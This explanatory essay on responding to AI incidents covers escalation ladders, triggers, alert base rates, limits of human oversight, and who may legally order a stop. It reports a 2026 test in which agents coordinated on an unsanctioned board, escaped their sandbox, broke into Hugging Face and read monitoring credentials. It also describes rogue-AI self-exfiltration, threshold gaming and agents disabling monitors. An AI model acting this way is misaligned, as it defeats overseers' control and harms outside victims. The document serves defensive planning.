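The right response to an adversarial system also depends on how capable it is and how widely it has spread. A capable system that has just escaped may still depend on a few machines that people can identify, a brief period Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window. A swarm of weaker agents that copy themselves across cloud services and home devices is hard to find in full. Closing one data centre might stop the newly escaped system but would barely affect the swarm.

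Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measures would cause. Responders have to count the damage they expect as well as the damage already done, because a system in the self-exfiltration window may have harmed nobody yet, and by the time the damage is large, the window will have closed. Expected damage is much harder to estimate. The classification is also partly circular, because Gruetzemacher defines each class of incident by the response it deserves, so someone facing a real incident still needs an independent way to judge its severity.

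Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that he has not explained how to tell an accidental case from an adversarial one as it begins. This matters because his two approaches treat restarting differently. An operator who resets quickly after an accident loses little, but doing so after an adversarial incident gives the AI system another chance. When nobody knows which kind of incident it is, it is safer to stop the system automatically, as for an accident, and keep it stopped until someone has checked, as for an adversary. The drawback is that false stops will last longer. The stopping mechanism may also come under attack, so he wants it to disconnect the system by default if anyone compromises the mechanism.

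### What fixed steps gain and lose

One of Gruetzemacher's models for the accidental case is the stock market. US exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous day's close, according to the government's investor guide, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. The broker Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* explains that a fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day. The law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that the 7 per cent halt can happen only once a day.

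Fixed steps spare people from deciding what to do during a panic. On 9 March 2020, the index fell 7 per cent within five minutes of the start of trading, which triggered the first halt (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*). Nobody had to establish why prices were falling or persuade the exchanges to act. Traders also knew in advance how long the halt would last.

But fixed steps go out of date. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, the thresholds for halting trading until February 2013 were falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in a different index, the Dow Jones. A 7 per cent fall would not have stopped trading under those rules. An AI developer's limits go out of date faster, because a limit that suits this year's agents may be far too loose for next year's.

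People also change their behaviour as a threshold approaches. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with a circuit breaker and found that volatility rises sharply near the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the paper's analysis of real trading supports it. MIT Sloan reported that Hui Chen also questioned whether the exchanges needed to halt so often during a major economic shock. An index can fall because of bad news, which a pause does not change.

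China's experience was worse. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to steady prices and slowed the market in finding new ones. Critics said that the thresholds were too low and too close together, so the first halt hurried the market towards the second. The exchanges soon suspended the scheme. If the triggers for an AI agent's rungs are also close together, one disturbance may set off several rungs before anyone can tell whether the first one worked.

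The comparison with markets has limits, because exchanges have an index that everyone accepts, and no such number exists for the harm an AI agent is doing. Fixed steps work best where the operator can count something closely tied to the harm, such as payments per minute or files deleted. Even then, an agent that knows the limit is 100 payments an hour can send 99. An operator can make this harder by hiding the exact limits from the agent and also counting over longer periods.

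### Last-resort options

The highest rungs of the ladder for an adversarial system are measures that would affect the whole world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three of them for the research organisation RAND. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread or was about to spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

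One option is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude, which would send electromagnetic pulses through electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But each detonation would produce a field near peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations, spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, so computers inside data centres might survive while the power grid outside failed. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

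Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks could be attempted in three ways:

- The largest network operators could withdraw the routing information that directs traffic across the internet. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
- The operators of the root servers, which support the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, however, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
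- Teams could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some.

A shutdown would also disrupt banking, traffic control, emergency services and the industrial systems that run critical infrastructure. It would contain the AI without removing it, and the people hunting for it would have to coordinate without the internet.

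The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. He considers these more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. If people restricted the hunter enough to control it, it might be too weak to win, but without restrictions it could become a second rogue AI. Gruetzemacher would use such programs mainly to remove what is left of the rogue AI after containment, because they don't cut it off from power or networks.

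The electromagnetic pulse and the internet shutdown cause great collateral damage because nobody knows exactly where the AI is running, so both have to hit infrastructure that everyone else depends on too. Vermeer expects AI programs to be more targeted and less destructive to infrastructure. Where authorities can identify the machines, he expects cutting the power to a data centre or a region to be a better choice. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. The existence of these last-resort measures is therefore a poor reason to delay earlier responses.

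### Does a mild first step give the system a warning?

The main objection to a ladder is that it gives a capable system warning and time to react. A throttled agent can detect that its requests are returning slowly, and an agent that has lost a tool receives an error. An agent trying to avoid being stopped can use that time to copy itself, create new accounts or delete its logs. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on people's home devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the system once the authorities relax restrictions. No one has shown an AI system doing this, but Vermeer's analysis suggests that people would have few good options if one did.

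The objection holds only if the system can notice the step, has some reason to resist, and still has the means to do so. Many incidents don't meet all three conditions. An agent that misremembers a file path is not trying to escape, so it is sensible to throttle it while an engineer investigates. But when a criminal is misusing the model, the step warns the criminal even if the model has no aims of its own, and the criminal may open new accounts before the next step.

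Sometimes people have time to step in. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but if it is right, even a slow team could have paused the agents in time. OpenAI now requires staff to pause flagged activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But in 30 minutes, an agent making 12 payments a minute can make 360. For severe cases, OpenAI is aiming for shutdown procedures that need no human decision.

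An organisation can also give an agent less warning by changing the order of its steps. It can first alert staff, record more of the agent's activity and prepare a network block, all without the agent noticing. The first step the agent can notice should then remove its means of escape, such as access to its own weights, permission to create accounts and connections to unfamiliar addresses. If the agent reacts when it is later throttled, it will have fewer ways to act. This works only if the agent cannot read the monitoring system or the team's messages.

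### Rules for skipping rungs

A graduated response doesn't have to begin at the bottom, and a measure that is likely to fail is not a candidate however mild it is. An organisation can write this into a few rules for the person on call:

- If the agent is copying itself, hiding its actions or interfering with its controls, begin with isolation or shutdown.
- If irreversible harm could occur before staff can see that a rung has failed and apply the next one, begin with the next one.
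- If the attacker already has a way around a rung, skip it, as the company did in the airborne-rabies case.
- If a rung fails and nobody can explain why, go straight to a full stop.
- Return to a lower rung only after someone has verified that the threat is gone.

The second rule depends on measured times. Suppose it takes four minutes to see that a throttle has failed and two more to isolate the agent. If the agent could delete the backups within five minutes, the operator should isolate it at once. If the backups are on a separate system that would take the agent an hour to reach, the operator has time to try the throttle first. Staff also need assurance that they won't be punished for skipping a rung in good faith. Otherwise they may work through every step to protect themselves.

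In some settings, a single hard stop is better than a ladder of responses. An AI developer testing an agent in a closed environment has no customers who depend on it, so a false stop wastes some computing time and delays an experiment. If the agent reaches an outside network it shouldn't have access to, the developer has little reason to try throttling it first. A hard stop is also better wherever harm is fast and irreversible and stopping is safe, which is why nuclear reactors have rapid shutdown systems.

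A hard stop is worse when halting the system could kill people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for his Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical supplies for billions. He might allow them, with extreme thresholds, for incidents in which people can no longer respond. The hardest cases are those in which the adversary is fast and a halt would be very harmful, since waiting for a person to decide may be fatal, and so may halting by mistake. Preparation can make that choice easier. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to shut down infrastructure if food supplies and backup power would let people survive it.

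The insurer has an easier choice. If payments rise unexpectedly, it can slow the connector to one payment a minute and ask the finance team to check the queue. If the agent tries to read another program's credentials, the on-call engineer should stop all 40 copies, suspend the connector and revoke the database credential without trying anything milder first. Claims will then wait until morning, which customers will dislike but can tolerate.

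## Setting triggers and time limits for the decision

The insurer's on-call engineer can stop all 40 copies of the claims agent in 30 seconds, but only after learning that something is wrong and deciding that it is serious enough. A trigger is the evidence or event that permits or requires a given rung. Two wrong payments within an hour or an alert from a monitoring program could be a trigger.

If a trigger requires a particular level of response, that response can start at once, but if the trigger only permits it, somebody has to weigh the evidence first, and the harm may continue in the meantime. Statutes set a few triggers, and companies choose the rest. Companies also have to set a time limit for the decision and choose what happens if nobody makes it.

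### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. Some broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. The timeline below, in UTC, combines OpenAI's technical report of 26 August with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

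| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the July outage do not grasp that the board exists |
| 27 June | A security tool reports agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the scanning to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared software service, and an alert follows | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it |
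| 7 July | The tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an attack by an unknown AI system | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff investigate |
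| 19 July, 17:37 | | Staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen credentials that match Hugging Face's investigation | It informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described an observation in May and a 27 June alert about scanning as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The May observation never reached the right people. The June alert reached responders two weeks before the break-in, and they correctly attributed the scanning to the test. But scanning looks normal in a test of hacking skills, so this explanation did not show that the agents were staying within bounds.

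Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings and of OpenAI's response on 19 July therefore comes from the company's own investigation.

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff connected the alert to the test only later, so they might not have known at that point which runs to pause. OpenAI is now building tools that halt tests by workload, type of agent or type of task.

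All three alerts at OpenAI fell on a weekend, and the one on 19 July came shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California. The agents also did most of their work inside Hugging Face over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, or about 160 every half hour. According to noze, Hugging Face's systems had not raised the severity of the alerts as they should have, so nobody connected the signals during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day.

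A victim can make its first response without knowing who the attacker is, but stopping an attack at its source requires attribution. Perez points out that Hugging Face expelled the intruder without identifying it. A trigger that required the attacker's identity would have delayed this defence for days. But Hugging Face could only protect its own systems. The agents kept running and attacked OpenAI's network until OpenAI, the only party that could stop them, noticed on 19 July.

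Investigators also need tools that work during an incident. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weights model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

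### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity continuously and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. People then respond in three steps:

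1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring finds concerning activity.
2. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
3. If the teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent may have an hour between detection and the pause. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first looked at its internal configuration. If staff had been paged at that first look and had used their full half hour, they would have been too late to prevent the sharing, but they could still have stopped the runs before most of the intrusion.

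The most important part of the new procedure is that the activity stops unless somebody finds a reason to continue, so doubt and disagreement both lead to a pause. In June, the default was to let the test continue. The rule still relies on people to carry it out, and paged staff may not answer. OpenAI is working on a mechanism that would end a test automatically if they don't respond within a short time.

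Much also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The June responders could have declared one under a loose definition, because they knew where the scanning came from. A stricter definition would require them to show that the agent had not crossed a boundary. OpenAI says it is writing severity-based triggers for attempts to bypass boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of other companies' security. Such triggers would leave a tired responder with less to interpret.

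OpenAI itself claims that this monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the breach, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains reasons to discount the claim. The monitoring was not running on the July tests, and OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident again is easier than catching an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also had an alert two weeks before the breach, so earlier warning would have helped only if it had led to a pause.

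OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its Astra models use tools, and for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its later training pauses were separate and much broader. People decide on shutdowns for now, but The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI told two members of Congress on 2 September that its engineers were building the automatic shutdown it wants for severe cases.

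### Why most alarms will be false

Dangerous runs are rare, so even a good monitor will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 agent runs a day, of which two are dangerous. Its monitor flags 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones:

- Dangerous runs flagged: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- Harmless runs flagged: 9,998 × 0.005 ≈ 50
- Total alerts: about 52
- Share of alerts that are real: 1.8 ÷ 51.8 ≈ 3.5 per cent

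Only about one alert in 29 comes from a dangerous run, because harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by 5,000 to one. The base rate, which is the probability of danger before any alert, is 0.02 per cent, so an alert makes danger more than 170 times as likely. A responder can correctly judge that an alert is probably false and still be wrong to let the run continue.

A monitor that caught both dangerous runs would barely raise the share of real alerts, to 3.8 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent instead would raise it to about 26 per cent.

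A second check on each flagged run can achieve something similar. If it forwards 90 per cent of the real alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, staff receive about four alerts a day, of which 39 per cent are real. However, the company misses an average of 0.38 dangerous runs a day instead of 0.2. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but the same trick may get past two monitors built on the same model.

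Ninety per cent detection may be optimistic, since Anthropic's monitoring caught only half of the malicious behaviour in its tests. At that rate, the company in the example would miss one dangerous run every day, and only 2 per cent of its alerts would be real. Axios also reported that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system.

If each of the 52 alerts takes half an hour to investigate, the company needs 26 hours of staff time a day, slightly more than one person working around the clock. This would be manageable if the alerts arrived evenly, but a single incident can set off dozens at once, and the half-hour limit will then run out on most of them before anyone has looked at them.

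### Choosing a rung

Staff rarely know whether an alarm is real when they have to act. They can still compare the rungs by their expected cost:

*C + pH*(1 − *r*)

*C* is the cost of using the rung, *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm if nobody intervenes, and *r* is the share of that harm the rung prevents. The second part of the formula is the harm staff should still expect if they use the rung. The best choice is the rung with the lowest total.

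Suppose that *H* is $1 billion. The last three columns give the expected cost, in millions of dollars, at three levels of probability:

| Rung | *C* | *r* | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 3.5% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 35.0 | 500.0 |
| Throttle | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24.6 | 350.1 |
| Pause | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 101.0 |
| Shut down | 50 | 0.99 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 55.0 |

For example, pausing when the probability is 3.5 per cent costs $1 million plus 0.035 × $1,000 million × 0.2, or $8 million. Throttling is cheapest when the probability is 0.1 per cent, pausing at 3.5 per cent and shutdown at 50 per cent. An ordinary alert from the monitor in the previous example therefore justifies a pause, even though more than 96 in 100 such alerts are false.

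Throttling becomes better than doing nothing at a probability of about 0.03 per cent. Pausing becomes better than throttling at about 0.18 per cent, and shutdown becomes better than pausing at about 26 per cent. Staff don't need a precise estimate of *p*, since pausing is the best choice anywhere between 0.2 and 25 per cent.

On these figures, "conclusively" in OpenAI's rule could mean that an investigation must reduce the probability from 3.5 per cent to below 0.18 per cent, about a twentieth of its starting value, before staff lift the pause. A plausible innocent explanation would usually not be enough. If the investigation instead raises the probability above 26 per cent, staff should move up to shutdown.

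### Where the numbers mislead

The answer depends heavily on the harm, *H*, which nobody can measure in advance. If *H* were $10 million instead of $1 billion, an alert with a 3.5 per cent chance of being real would justify only throttling, which would be only slightly better than doing nothing. A company also has a reason to underestimate *H*, because it pays for a pause while other people may suffer much of the harm. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI's test should stop on 27 June.

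A rung prevents less harm the later it is used. Suppose staff debate for so long that a pause prevents only 20 per cent of the harm instead of 80 per cent. At a probability of 3.5 per cent, the expected cost of the pause rises from $8 million to $29 million. Throttling at once would have had a lower expected cost, $24.6 million, than the late pause.

The two examples are also hard to reconcile. If each of the two dangerous runs a day threatened $1 billion in damage, the runs that the monitor missed would cost $200 million a day on average. Pausing for every alert would cost only $52 million. A company in that position should stop running the agents altogether. In practice, most dangerous runs would do far less damage, so the company should sort its alerts by severity and estimate *H* separately for each group.

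Treating every alert as a separate event is another mistake. The agents in the July incident shared discoveries, so trouble in one run made trouble in others more likely. Each signal can also look unimportant by itself. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face on the thousands of weak signals, in which many failed attempts hid the successful one. Hugging Face found the intrusion when an AI system correlated such signals. A company can set a trigger for several weak alerts that share an account, a tool or a destination.

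For unprecedented harm, *p* is a guess, but a table of results can make it look like a measurement. The formula is more useful for planning than during an emergency. A team can work out beforehand which assumptions would change its choice and turn the results into simple triggers, so the person on call doesn't have to do the calculation.

### The limits of human supervision

A responder who dismissed every alert in the base-rate example would be right 96.5 per cent of the time. After weeks of false alarms, people therefore learn to dismiss the next one quickly, and the 30-minute rule does little to stop them from deciding too hastily that an alarm is false.

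People who watch for a rare event also get worse at spotting it. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. A monitoring program removes the need to stare at a screen, but somebody still has to judge the alerts it sends.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates and to stop looking for other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task an imperfect automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, those participants missed it more often than people who had no aid. Staff at an AI company could similarly take the absence of alerts from a monitor as proof that the agents are behaving well.

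In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such experiments and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. In the University of York's post, McDermid adds that people may be unwilling to override technology they have learnt to trust, even when they should.

Official policies often assume that people can do this work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded from the evidence that people are generally unable to perform the oversight required of them. He also argued that the policies give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the people operating them. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight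 works before relying on it.

The policies Green studied mainly concern decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit. An engineer responding to a runaway agent has a different task and usually less time, but Green's demand for evidence still applies. A company that promises a decision within 30 minutes should know how often its staff have reached the right one in that time.

### Knight Capital and the cost of minutes

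On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an obsolete function, which the new system activated by accident. The firm's software made about four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

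Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm's main tool for monitoring its positions had no automatic alarm, so people had to watch it. While the faulty system was still trading, staff tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers as well and increased the losses.

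Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute, although some of it came from selling the unwanted shares afterwards. At that rate, a 30-minute investigation would have cost about $300 million. Staff should investigate while a system keeps running only if the expected harm per minute is below the cost of pausing it for a minute. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *h* is the harm per minute if it is, and *c* is the cost per minute of a pause, staff should pause first whenever *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *h*. If halting the trading system had cost Knight $100,000 a minute, any probability of a real fault above 1 per cent would have justified pausing immediately.

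Knight's software was not an AI system and did nothing to prevent a shutdown, yet the firm, which already controlled its servers, needed 45 minutes to stop the trading. A half-hour limit suits activity that does its damage over hours, but it is far too long for a system that can lose $10 million in one minute.

### Automatic stops and human ones

Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide how to respond. An automatic stop acts within seconds at any hour, and repeated false alarms do not make it less responsive. OpenAI already uses one for some customers. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The company cautions that a flag shows only that the actions need review, and that the system can miss problems or interrupt legitimate work. The system's coverage also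 depends on how a customer's software connects to the model.

Stopping one conversation by mistake does little harm, but the same error rate would be intolerable for a whole service. In the base-rate example, an automatic shutdown on every alert would cause about 50 false stops a day, at $50 million each. An attacker who learned the trigger could also set it off to shut down the service. A person can notice that an alert makes no sense in context, as officers have done with false warnings of nuclear attack. McDermid would want assurance that an automatic switch detects the boundary reliably in every situation where people use the system, and that the shutdown itself is safe.

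Whether a system should stop automatically or wait for a person to decide depends mainly on how fast the harm grows and how much damage a false stop does. When harm grows quickly and a false stop does little damage and is reversible, the system should stop automatically and a person should decide whether to resume. When harm grows slowly and stopping is dangerous, a person should decide first. If harm grows quickly and stopping is also dangerous, the operator can automate a milder response and use the time it gains to decide on the next step.

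The insurer can turn the responses it planned for its claims agent into triggers with time limits and defaults. The first threshold allows for the connector's normal rate of 12 payments a minute:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Human decision | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments exceed 20 a minute | Automatically throttle to one a minute | Finance team checks the queue within 15 minutes | Suspend the connector |
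| The agent tries to read another program's credentials | Automatically stop all copies, suspend payments and revoke the database credential | Engineer investigates before any restart | Everything stays stopped |
| The bank reports a wrong payment | Page the finance team | Team decides within 5 minutes | Suspend the connector |
| The monitoring stops sending data | Automatically pause all copies | Engineer checks the monitor within 30 minutes | The pause continues |

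The last trigger covers failures that cannot produce an alert, including an agent disabling its own monitoring. It will also pause the agent during ordinary monitor crashes. The insurer should record how often these happen and repair an unreliable monitor, because staff will otherwise be tempted to switch the trigger off. After a hailstorm, thousands of genuine claims may arrive at once, so the finance team should be able to raise the payment threshold for a few days without removing it.

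## Deciding who may order a stop

The insurer's plan gives every decision about the claims agent to its own staff. This works while the damage stays inside the company, but outsiders may also want the agent stopped, such as the model's developer, the bank, an insurance regulator or a judge. Stopping authority, the recognised power to order a stop, matters most when these parties disagree, because without a rule, whoever is able to shut the agent down makes the decision.

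### Six candidates

| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, the organisation using the system | Sees trouble early and can act in seconds | Loses business during a pause; can stop only its own copies |
| Developer | Knows the model best; can withdraw it from all hosted customers | Judges its own product; sees little of what customers' programs do |
| Infrastructure owner, such as a cloud company | Can act when the operator refuses or has lost control | Knows least about the system; may cut off other customers |
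| Regulator | Can protect people who are not customers and can compel a company | Depends on companies for information and for carrying out the order |
| Court | Independent; hears both sides and gives reasons | Needs someone to bring a case; usually acts after the harm |
| Head of government | Can coordinate agencies and deal with other states; answers to voters | Has strong political motives and little time for technical detail |

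In the incident records that Perez analysed, the harmful system was stopped in 241 cases. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of them, government agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34. A built-in technical stop worked in only 32. Who acted in reported incidents is weak evidence about who should act in future ones, but the figures suggest that no single candidate can replace the others.

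Regulators can act quickly when they already have the legal power. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, all before investigators had established the cause. Courts are slower, and Perez considers them poorly suited both to small harms spread over many people and to catastrophes that unfold in hours.

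Several parties can hold the authority to stop a system if the limits on each one's power reflect the damage a mistaken stop would do. The insurer can let any on-call engineer stop the claims agent, because a mistaken stop would at worst leave claims unpaid for a night. A cloud company should need stronger grounds to close a region that hospitals also use, and a government should need even stronger grounds to withdraw a model from a whole country. It should be harder to get permission to restart a system than to stop it.

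Authority to order a stop is of little use if nobody has built the means to carry it out. In 35 of the incidents involving agents or other autonomous systems, Perez judged that the ability to stop the system was possible in principle but missing. The missing element was technical in 30 of them and legal authority in only five. The recipient of an order also has to know that it is genuine. An attacker who can impersonate a regulator by phone can halt a company's business, so the company should agree in advance with each authority on how to authenticate orders. The agent should have no part in checking them.

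### Civilian control of armies and of companies

Under civilian control of the armed forces, officers obey a minister or president, who answers to a legislature and to voters, and the law binds all of them. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies this chain of command to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

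The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Two civilian under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review many of these weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Civilians therefore exercise most of their control beforehand, when they decide which weapons to field and under what limits. The directive excludes cyber weapons, so it would not cover a military AI agent that breaks into computer networks.

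A state owns its weapons and commands the people who use them, but it doesn't own a private company's model, and the company's engineers have no duty to obey the president. A government that wants to stop the model therefore needs a legal power to do so, and the company can challenge the order in court. The main argument for such a power is that a powerful model can harm people who never chose to use it and have no say in how the company runs it. The case against it is that officials usually know less about the model than the company does and may have their own reasons for wanting it stopped.

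Civilian control also limits what officials may order. A minister who orders the army to act illegally abuses that control, and so does an official who halts a company's model without a legal basis or an explanation. The first large American stop of an AI model raised this problem.

### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released the same model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

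The Commerce Department's order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access.

The government cited a way to get around the safeguards, but it did not publish the order or any specific finding about national security, and it did not state the order's legal basis. Anthropic disputed how dangerous the method was and objected that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

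The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June. Access returned on 30 June, once Anthropic had a filter against the method. The company redeployed Fable worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Supporters of the order can say that it produced a repair in under three weeks. But the nature of the repair suggests that a narrower order might have been enough, such as one requiring Anthropic to block the method within a few days or withdraw the affected functions. The government may have known of a danger that justified the broader order, but it published no finding, so nobody outside the government can judge whether it did.

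The U.S. government also used informal pressure that month. At its request, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest, although the company's agreements with the government were voluntary. An executive order on AI, signed a week before the Anthropic directive, had given security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead, and did not create a mandatory approval process for new models. According to Perez, none of those officials took part in stopping Fable.

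### What existing law provides

The forty instruments in Perez's survey range from statutes and international agreements to technical standards and company policies. The seven with binding rules on stopping are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a running system. The other four act on a service or on somebody's use of it.

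The older Korean act lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when needed to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the act only lets a minister recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a stop that the company cannot carry out. The act also does not specify which agency should take the lead.

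Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension.

The EU AI Act has the opposite gap to Korea's. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to build in a means of interrupting it, but no public authority can use this stop. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. However, the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer may have no independent way to discover the risk.

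National authorities in the EU can order a company to withdraw a system or disable its use, usually after giving it up to 15 working days to correct the problem. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a product with a lasting defect better than an agent that is doing damage now. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

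China's rules mainly serve to control information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the circumstances are serious. Its 2026 measures on human-like AI services also require providers themselves to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat.

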